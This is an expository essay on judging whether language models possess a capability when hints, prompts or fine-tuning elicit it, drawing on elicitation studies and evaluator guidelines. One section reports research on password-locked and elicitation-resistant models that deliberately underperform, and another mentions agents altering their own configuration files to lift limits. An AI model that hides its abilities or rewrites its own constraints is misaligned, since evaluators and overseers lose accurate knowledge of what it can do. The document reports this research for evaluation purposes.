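For judging examples, the rate is twice the share of wrong answers. Mancoridis and colleagues doubled it so that a rate of 1 would mean chance performance, since guessing gets half of these yes-or-no questions right. A LessWrong forum post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that the doubling makes the numbers look bigger and harder to interpret. But the post also halves the rates for writing and editing, to 20%, although the paper describes doubling only for tasks where a guess has a 50% chance of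 being right.

The post's more serious objection is that Mancoridis and colleagues assume a person who can define a concept can also use it, but didn't test people on the same tasks. Students often memorise definitions they can't apply, so it is unclear how unusual the models' failures are. The post's author also questions the use of 40 responses from a Reddit forum as the psychology examples, though experts labelled them. He or she still accepts the results as some evidence that models generalise poorly, and doubts that people would fail 20 to 30% of the time.

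Mancoridis and colleagues also had models write either an example of a concept or something that wasn't one, then judge their own text in a separate query. On average, the judgment didn't match what the model had been asked to write about 11% of the time. The rate was about 32% for GPT-4o but under 2% for OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model. These rates are half the scores in the paper, which doubles them. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

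Later studies found similar gaps in other subjects. In *CORE*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o exercises from a university algebra textbook and asked it to describe the concept behind those it had failed through a conceptual error. It usually did so accurately. For example, GPT-4o correctly stated the rational root theorem: if a fraction in lowest terms solves a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, its numerator divides the constant term and its denominator divides the leading coefficient (2x − 3 = 0 has the root 3/2). But it misjudged a problem that swapped the numerator and denominator.

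Gao and colleagues give no count of these cases, and their numerical evidence is weaker than it looks. They had models answer each quiz question in its original form and with the options in three other orders. Qwen2-Math-7B answered 74.3% of the original questions correctly, but got all four versions right for only 45.9%. The researchers attribute the drop to shallow heuristics, but random errors unrelated to the order would also lower the score, because the model has to be right four times. If those errors were independent, a model with 74.3% accuracy would get all four versions right for only about 30% of the questions.

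*Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) compared what models stated with what they did in an economics task about competing sellers. GPT-4.1-mini stated the right principle in about 37 of 135 judgments and acted correctly on it in one of those. Most of its statements were wrong, so the model had gaps in its knowledge as well as trouble applying it.

A model can have relevant knowledge and still usually fail to apply it. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) reports that a Llama model recognised characters' mental states 99.4% of the time but correctly answered only 27.5% of the questions that required applying that information. Prompts and training narrowed the gap, but the paper cautions that this improvement alone doesn't establish that the original model already had the knowledge it needed.

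*KLEAR* (2026), a Korean benchmark, keeps the required knowledge the same while making it harder to apply. For three Korean models, the share of failures due to application rose from 37.3% at the easiest level to 76.9% at the hardest, while the share due to missing knowledge fell from 41.8% to 14.3%. Supplying the knowledge and then explaining how to apply it raised accuracy at the hardest level by a further 2.9 to 15.3 points across eight models, compared with supplying the knowledge alone. Much of a problem's difficulty can therefore remain after a model is given the formula, if it isn't obvious how to use it.

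*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a "knowing-doing gap" in which a model writes a correct algorithm but makes mistakes when it follows the steps itself. Having software run the algorithm avoids the problem. Ran and colleagues' models answered by writing programs, so this gap explains little of their failure on outside problems.

### Models with a known hidden ability

Nobody can check whether the results of these tests are correct for an ordinary model, so researchers have trained models with a known hidden ability. Greenblatt and colleagues trained models that perform well when the prompt contains a password and otherwise perform like a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the ability without the password.

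A single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as mathematics and programming. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations. When the task was to explain a fault in code, a large gap remained after training on the reference explanations, probably because the model couldn't imitate them well. Reinforcement learning also recovered most of the hidden performance when the researchers could recognise good answers but had only poor demonstrations, unless the demonstrations were too poor.

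*The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 paper, compares fine-tuning, prompting, and steering (changing a model's internal activations as it runs) on password-locked models and a new type designed to resist elicitation. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the ability of both types, but steering failed. On programming tasks, only fine-tuning recovered the ability of the more resistant type. So if a prompt, such as a warning, fails to elicit an ability, that is only weak evidence that the model lacks it.

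Formula failures may differ from password locks, though. In Greenblatt and colleagues' experiments, demonstrations from one group of problems also led to good performance on others, as if a single barrier held back the whole ability. By contrast, training Qwen3-8B on some of Ran and colleagues' mechanisms helped it little with the rest, which looks more like many separate gaps.

### How much input or training a behaviour needs

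Instead of asking whether an ability is present, one can measure how much it takes to bring it out. Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, does this with soft prompts, which are lists of numbers that go into the model's input in place of ordinary tokens. Training adjusts those numbers to produce the behaviour and leaves the model itself unchanged. The "conditional distance" is the smallest number of soft tokens that makes the model good enough at the task:

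distance = min{n : L(n) ≤ T},

where L(n) is the model's error with n soft tokens and T is the largest acceptable error.

Nordby tested small models, mostly with 70 to 410 million parameters. With four soft tokens, they could repeat a single token almost perfectly. In chess, the smallest model kept improving until it had about 512 soft tokens, and even the best-scoring model struggled to produce valid moves. Nordby suggests that these models have little latent chess ability and that the soft prompts mainly improved surface features such as the format of the moves. Limited computing power cut most of the training short, so some of the measured distances may be too long.

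*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, also from 2025, counts trained parameters instead. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one. Recovering 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters.

Ten parameters of 16 bits each hold at most 160 bits, the same as 20 characters of plain text. That is far too little to teach a broad skill, so most of the recovered performance must have come from the original model. But it is enough for one short formula, such as the harmonic mean, which takes nine characters when written as 2ab/(a+b). Random parameters would be poorly suited to storing it, but the small parameter count is still much stronger evidence that the model already knew a whole subject than that it already knew a single rule.

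A latent ability and an absent one can look identical in a model's behaviour, so *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) measures how many bits of information training adds. The method adds up the bits needed to encode each training example with the model just before it learns from that example, then subtracts the bits the final model would need for the same examples. Suppose four examples take 12, 7, 5 and 5 bits to encode during training and 5 bits each with the final model. The excess is 29 − 20 = 9 bits. A large improvement with a small excess would point towards elicitation. The paper uses simplified models to work out when that interpretation is sound.

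### Reading a hint's length as a distance

The length of the shortest hint that reliably works could serve as the same kind of measure. A model that gives 48 after a one-line warning is closer to solving the car problem alone than a model that needs half the solution.

The test needs many problems and one fixed hint. With a single problem, the shortest hint would be the answer itself, "48". Over a hundred trips with different speeds, a hint that lists the answers gets longer with every trip, while a hint about the method stays the same length.

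How much information a short hint supplies depends on what the model already knows. Suppose a model knows the formulas for the harmonic and geometric means and only has to choose between them. The hint "harmonic" then supplies one bit. Picking one formula from a handbook of 60 takes about six bits. A model that hasn't learned the harmonic mean gets nothing useful from the name, but the nine-character formula 2ab/(a+b) gives it the whole method. If we judged by the hint's length, we would wrongly conclude that this model almost had the ability already.

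Soft prompts have the same weakness. Even in Nordby's smallest model, each soft token consists of 512 adjustable numbers, so a long soft prompt could supply new information as well as elicit information already in the model.

A hint shorter than the shortest one found so far might also work. Even if ten warnings fail, an eleventh may succeed. Nordby's method automates the search, but it needs access to the model's parameters. Hint length is most informative when none of the hints contain the formula.

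## What counts as having a capability

Two researchers could disagree about whether a model can solve the round-trip problem because they mean different things by "can". This could happen even if they agreed on how often the model answers 48 with and without a warning, and on what it has stored.

The simplest way to define a capability is to set a threshold for the chance of success. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a task is within a model's capability if that chance is above a lower limit, which rules out lucky guesses, and out of reach if it is practically zero. A model that gets the round trip right in a fifth of its samples is probably between the two. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) also requires the model to perform well when the wording changes slightly. It calls a capability latent if prompting or steering can bring it out, and absent if the model has to be trained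 to have it.

Whether an ability can be brought out by prompting or only by training does not reliably show whether the model already had it. A prompt can contain the answer, so without a limit on what prompts may contain, almost every missing capability would count as latent. And models already have some abilities that only training can bring out, like the hidden programming ability in *The Elicitation Game*.

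### Succeeding when it tries

Philosophers have analysed human abilities with a conditional since at least G. E. Moore in the early twentieth century. On this account, a person can do something provided they would succeed if they tried. Applied to language models, this means a model has a capability if, under some choice of prompt and sampling method, it reliably succeeds whenever it tries.

Here, a model counts as trying a task if that task is the best explanation of its output, whether or not the model has intentions. One way to check is to change the question. The answer should change when the task requires it and stay the same when only the wording differs. A model given the prompt "Whatever the question, answer 48" gets the round trip right, but it still answers 48 when the speeds change. Its success doesn't count because it isn't finding an average speed.

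Under the same check, a model that answers 50 without a hint changes its answer when the speeds change and keeps it when the car becomes a van. But it also keeps answering 50 when equal times become equal distances, although the correct answer falls to 48. "It averages the two numbers" explains this better than "it finds the average speed". On that reading, the model never tried to find the average speed, so its wrong answers aren't evidence that it lacks the capability. If a warning then leads it to answer 48 for round trips while it still answers 50 for equal times, the warning has changed what the model tries to do and revealed a capability it already had.

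Counting a systematic mistake as success at some other task seems too generous. Almost any such mistake can be redescribed that way, and then a model that misapplies a formula every time never fails at anything. The conditional account allows for models that try and fail, so whether a model counts as trying depends on how many of the relevant changes in the problem its answer has to follow. A model that responds to the speeds but not to the times could be classified either way. Its written working might help decide. If it writes "average speed for the whole trip = (60 + 40)/2", it is natural to call that a failed attempt at the trip problem.

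The account is clearer about the formula hint. If a model is told to use 2·v1·v2/(v1 + v2) and answers 48 for both round trips and equal-time trips, it is just evaluating the formula, which is wrong for equal-time trips. The hint has changed the task, so a correct answer for the round trip is not evidence that the model can find average speeds.

A hint that states the principle is harder to judge. A model that is told that average speed is total distance over total time can get both kinds of trip right, and trips with unequal legs too. Its answers change exactly when they should, so on the conditional account it has the capability. But it may have just learned the rule from the prompt. A model with a French–English dictionary in its prompt could pass the same check for translation. The conditional account works well for identifying which task a model performs, but not for finding out where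 the model got the knowledge to perform it.

### When the test gets in the way

Linguists distinguish competence, what a speaker knows, from performance, what the speaker does on a given occasion. Tiredness or distraction can spoil performance. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) borrow a related idea from child psychology. Children often fail a test because of its "task demands", meaning difficulties unrelated to the ability it is supposed to measure. The psychologist Chaz Firestone has raised a similar worry, that comparisons between people and machines can be unfair if the test hinders one side more than the other.

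Hu and Frank tested 13 open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on four kinds of task. One kind is closely related to the car problem. In one example, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The quick answer for the coat is $3, but the correct one is $1.50. In the demanding version of the test, the model had to write an answer. In the easier version, the researchers only checked whether the model gave the correct answer a higher probability than the quick one.

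The easier versions generally gave better results, and on three of the four kinds of task they helped small models more than large ones. On the fourth kind, with the chair and the coat, the difference between small and large models was not statistically significant. The larger models strongly favored the quick answer, even when they only had to rank the two answers. So on the problems most like the car trip, a simpler test did not reveal a hidden ability in those models. They were base models, much less capable than current ones, and a modern reasoning model might behave differently.

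Ranking two answers is also weaker evidence of a capability than producing one. To rank 48 above 50, a model only needs some indication that 50, the midpoint, is wrong, and it would get half of such comparisons right by guessing. Hu and Frank's smallest models gave the correct answer a slightly higher probability than the quick one, but they gave other, atypical answers a much higher probability than either.

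Choosing the formula is part of finding an average speed, so the story about the car is not a task demand that excuses the model's answer of 50. A strict answer format or speeds with six decimal places would be task demands, because they would get in the way of finding an average speed. Deciding whether the plain average applies is the main part of the task, since the division that follows is trivial. The story would be a distraction only if the test were meant to measure whether the model can calculate a harmonic mean. Krohn-Grimberghe's objection that MedCalc-Bench mostly tests memorised formulas is also about what the test is for.

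Testers can avoid some of this dispute by scoring the parts separately. *MISR* (Fronsdal and Lindner, 2024) gives AI agents tasks that they can complete only by changing their own set-up. In one, the agent has to solve a long series of problems, but a settings file limits how many messages it can send. The difficulty levels distinguish recognising that a change is necessary from making it, and an extra version tells the agent exactly what to change. An agent that passes this version and fails the ordinary one can edit the file but didn't recognise that it needed to. Carefully written general instructions raised performance by 5 to 20%, depending on the task, which Fronsdal and Lindner take as a sign of latent ability.

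*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a paper on models that handle images as well as text, reports three scores for a task that depends on an earlier step. "Natural capability" is the success rate when the model does the earlier step itself, "intrinsic capability" is the rate when it is given the correct result of that step, and "resilience capability" is the rate when it is given a wrong one. In the car problem, the earlier step is choosing the formula. Suppose a model scores 20%, 98% and 2% respectively. It can do the calculation but seldom chooses the right formula, and a wrong suggestion makes it abandon most of the correct choices it would have made alone. Reporting all three scores is more useful than a yes or no, and it avoids having to decide which one is the real capability.

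### Crediting only what the hint left out

Under the stricter argument from information, the model gets credit only for what the hint did not supply. If the hint gave the full formula, that is little more than putting in two numbers. If the hint gave the principle, the model still had to recognize that the two legs take different times, calculate those times and combine them, so it gets credit for most of the mathematics but not for knowing the rule. If the hint was only a warning, the model gets credit for the whole method but not for noticing that the usual one fails.

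A warning can make a model look more capable than it is, because it can supply more information than its words suggest. Suppose a model can compute both the plain average and the harmonic mean but can't determine which one a trip needs. On a test with equal numbers of round trips and equal-time trips, it picks at random and scores 50%. An experimenter then adds "The plain average is wrong here" to the round trips only. The model can now score 100% by using the harmonic mean when the sentence is present and the plain average when it is absent. The sentence contains no formula, but its presence or absence supplies the one bit of information per question that the model lacked. Adding "The plain average is sometimes wrong" to every question would prevent this, because the sentence would appear with both kinds of trip.

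The difficulty gets worse when someone who knows the answer chooses the prompt. Suppose a researcher tries 64 harmless-looking prompts on a single problem and keeps one that produces the correct answer, 48. A model that picked at random from 20 plausible speeds would give 48 for at least one of the 64 prompts 96% of the time. The chosen prompt might be "Take a deep breath", which contains no information about speeds, but the researcher's choice of one prompt from 64 can convey up to six bits.

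Choosing one prompt for its total score over 100 trips spreads those six bits over all of them, or about 0.06 bits per trip. If the researcher then uses the chosen prompt on new trips, the choice can't reveal the answers for those trips. The prompt may still teach the model a method, so someone also has to read it.

The argument gives only a minimum for how much of the method the model had. A hint can supply something the model already had, so a success doesn't show what the model lacked.

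### What safety evaluators count

For people who test models for dangerous abilities, underestimating a model is the more serious mistake, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) makes avoiding it a priority. Elicitation, as AISI describes it in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, includes prompts that break a task into parts, tools such as a Python interpreter, choosing the best of several answers, and having copies of a model criticise one another. The institute cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as five to twenty times more training compute would. Its researchers set a baseline, run a pilot study, guard against leaks of test data, and report failed attempts as well as successful ones.

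Some of these techniques clearly add something to the model. An interpreter does arithmetic that the model might get wrong, and a person or program has to choose the best of many answers. By the argument from information, part of the credit should go to the interpreter or to whoever or whatever chooses the answer. That matters little to the institute, which wants to know what people could use the model to achieve.

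The elicitation guidelines from METR (2024), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, sort failures into three kinds. "Spurious" failures have an easy fix that works for nearly every task, so evaluators should fix them and count the resulting success. "Real" failures have no obvious fix and count against the model, although evaluators should first make a good-faith effort to reduce them on practice tasks. "Tradeoffs" have an easy fix for one kind of task that may cause problems on another.

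A failure caused by missing knowledge is spurious if a few facts or pieces of advice, included in every prompt, would fix it. It is real if the model needs a fact or hint specific to one task. A failure caused by a bad habit, such as giving up early, counts as spurious only if an attentive person with no expertise in the subject could spot and correct the habit. Misusing the plain average doesn't meet this condition, because many attentive people would make the same mistake.

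METR wrote the guidelines for autonomous agents, but they can also be applied to the car problem. For a model that gives 50 unaided and reliably gives 48 after each hint, the table compares the guidelines with the two philosophical accounts.

| Hint | Conditional account | Argument from information | METR's guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Check your method." | Has the capability | Had everything it needed | Spurious failure, so the success counts |
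| "The plain average of the speeds is wrong here." | Has it, if it also gets other kinds of trip right | Had the method, but may not notice when to use it | Real failure |
| "Average speed is total distance over total time." | Has it, if it also gets other kinds of trip right | Could work from the rule, but may not have known it | Real failure |
| "Use 2·v1·v2/(v1 + v2)." | Can evaluate a formula | Could put in two numbers | Real failure |

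The disagreement is sharpest in the second row. Success after a warning is good evidence of stored knowledge, but METR would still count the original failure against the model because somebody had to know that this particular problem was a trap. The standing instruction "Use the harmonic mean for speeds" would be a tradeoff, because it corrects answers about round trips but causes wrong answers about equal-time trips. Evaluators may repair tradeoffs during the test, or repair them on practice tasks and count any remaining failures against the model, so the same model could pass or fail depending on which they choose.

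METR calls its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses". When it made them, it had not yet run a full evaluation with them or confirmed that the three kinds of failure are natural groups. In a guide to its evaluations, METR also warns that mistakenly treating a failure as spurious can make a model look more capable than it is. To guard against underestimating a model, evaluators should declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically, and ideally a second team then tries to improve it.

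Elicitation has also entered European regulation. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a chapter on safety and security. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act's underlying rules, which are mandatory, took effect in August 2025, with enforcement by the Commission starting a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The overview adds that companies may show compliance without following the code.

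*Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) summarises the code's appendix on elicitation. Companies that sign the code must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods and minimise under-elicitation. The methods must match what potential misusers could do and the context in which the company expects people to use the model. These methods include fine-tuning, tools, prompt engineering and more computing time per answer. Under these terms, capability depends on who is using the model, so a hint that a chemist could write belongs in the test if chemists are among the potential misusers.

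### Expert hints and novice users

It is less clear how to treat that hint if the malicious user of concern is a novice. UK AISI notes that malicious users differ in technical skill, in computing resources, and in the expertise needed to write good prompts and judge the answers. A novice could be unable to do either. Someone who believes the average speed is 50 has no reason to warn the model against using the plain average, and may think the model is wrong if it answers 48.

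Whether a model can do something is also a different question from whether a given person can do it with the model. An expert's hint is evidence of what a novice can do with the model only if the novice could get the hint. Often that is easy, because one expert can find a prompt that works for a whole class of problems and post it online for anyone to use. *The Elicitation Game* points out that people have sometimes elicited latent capabilities long after a model's release, so a test with today's novices could soon be out of date.

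A hint that someone has to write afresh for each problem doesn't spread in this way, so it should count only for a user who has an expert at hand. Even then the model may contribute little, because a person who knows that the plain average fails here, and why, has nearly reached the answer of 48. But an expert might know that the linear rule fails for doubled carbon dioxide without remembering the logarithmic one, and a model that supplies it after a warning has added something valuable.

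A reasonable rule for novices would be to count reusable prompts and exclude hints that require having solved the particular problem. METR's distinction between general and task-specific advice is similar, but stricter about prompts that work for only one subject, such as the principle for average speeds. A novice could copy that kind of prompt as easily as any other.

### Reliability without help

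A company that builds a product on a model needs to know how often the model is right without hints. A model that solves the round trip in one attempt out of five will almost certainly solve it at least once in 20 attempts. A safety evaluator might count that as a capability, but a delivery company couldn't rely on the model to plan routes.

A success rate alone may not show whether a model is unable to do some tasks or only unreliable on them. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) separates models that have lost the ability to do some tasks from models that have become unreliable on them. Suppose two models each attempt ten problems four times. The first solves six problems on every attempt and never solves the other four, so 24 of its 40 attempts succeed. The second can also succeed 24 times by solving nine of the problems on some but not all attempts. The second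 model looks better if one success per problem is enough, but a user can depend only on the first, for the six problems it always solves.

The most detailed recent evidence on this comes from a team at Google. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each with an original and three close variants, and each model answered every question six times. Besides pass@k, the team reports pass^k, the chance that k attempts are all correct. With c correct answers out of n, it is

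pass^k = C(c, k)/C(n, k).

If five of six answers are correct, pass@4 is 100% but pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%. The strictest score requires four out of four correct answers to each of the four questions in a family, or 16 out of 16.

The five best models answered 96 to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. On the strictest score, which requires 16 correct answers to the same question, they averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. If Astra's mistakes were spread randomly across the questions, its single-try accuracy of 97.8% would give a strictest score of only about 70%. Its actual score is much higher because its mistakes are concentrated on a few questions.

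Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely fail these tasks for lack of capability, since the best ones solved at least one question in every family. This is a weak test because a model needs only one success in 16 attempts across four questions to pass. Astra scored 97.8% on individual questions with one attempt and 97.9% with four, so it seems to fail about 2% of the questions every time. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall on the strictest score came from questions that a model got wrong in all six attempts.

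Whether such a failure is a missing capability depends on how broadly one describes the task. In most families with a failure, only one question gave the model trouble, so it could usually do the kind of task the family tests, except for one version. Similarly, in the car problem, a model that always answers 50 is right on every equal-time trip but wrong on every round trip with the same two speeds.

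Only a small part of the exam resembles formula misapplication. Visual mistakes account for 73% of the wrong answers, and in only 8% did the model solve the familiar version of a question or accept a false premise. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier panel had answered incorrectly, so everyday reliability is probably higher than these scores suggest. On the mathematical and rule-following questions, Astra scored 98.3% even by the strictest measure. People working alone without tools answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, but nobody tested them on the variants or for consistency.

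Reasoning time made a large difference to reliability. Kelly and colleagues found that reducing Gemini 4 Carbon's thinking effort from high to low lowered its strictest score on the mathematical and rule-following families from 97.5% to 55.1%. At both settings, it could still solve at least one question in every family of the exam. A company that cuts thinking to save money could lose much of the reliability it needs while the model's apparent capability stays the same.

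The company can also put the hint "average speed is total distance over total time" in every prompt. It should then measure reliability with the hint included, and it need not care whether the model already knew the rule. The conditional account allows for this by separating a general ability from an ability within one deployment. A model that always uses the plain average still has the ability within an app that only asks about equal-time trips.

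### The case for each verdict

The best argument that a successful hint reveals a capability is based on how we judge people. If a physics teacher says 50, hears "Are you sure?" and corrects it to 48, we conclude that she can solve the problem. A model that recovers after a general reminder, and sometimes reaches 48 unaided with valid working, seems to deserve the same verdict. Ran and colleagues' training results support this, since rewards alone turned many rare successes into regular ones. But we judge the teacher capable because she has solved such problems alone many times, whereas a model that answers 50 in nearly every sample normally gets the problem wrong.

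The recall-first prompt helped Qwen3.5-9B without naming a formula, but nobody could safely leave such problems to a model that has to be told to remember what it knows. This is the main reason to say that the hint only elicited knowledge and that the model still lacks the capability. But a company could put the same instruction at the start of every conversation. Users would then see a model that solves the problems by itself, although its parameters had not changed, and it would be odd if whether the model has the capability depended on who typed the instruction. The position is more convincing for instructions that can't stay in place because they spoil other answers, as the harmonic mean rule does.

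The view that the hint supplied the missing knowledge is strongest for uncommon formulas. On the atmospheric problems, stating the formula helped far more than a warning did. Once the prompt contains the logarithmic rule for carbon dioxide, only arithmetic remains, so a correct answer is not evidence of capability in climate science.

A calculator can't find the right numbers in a paragraph of text, though, and that can be the harder part, as when Zhong and colleagues' medical system misread patient notes. Applying a given formula is therefore a capability worth measuring, even if it is narrower than solving the problem without being given the formula.
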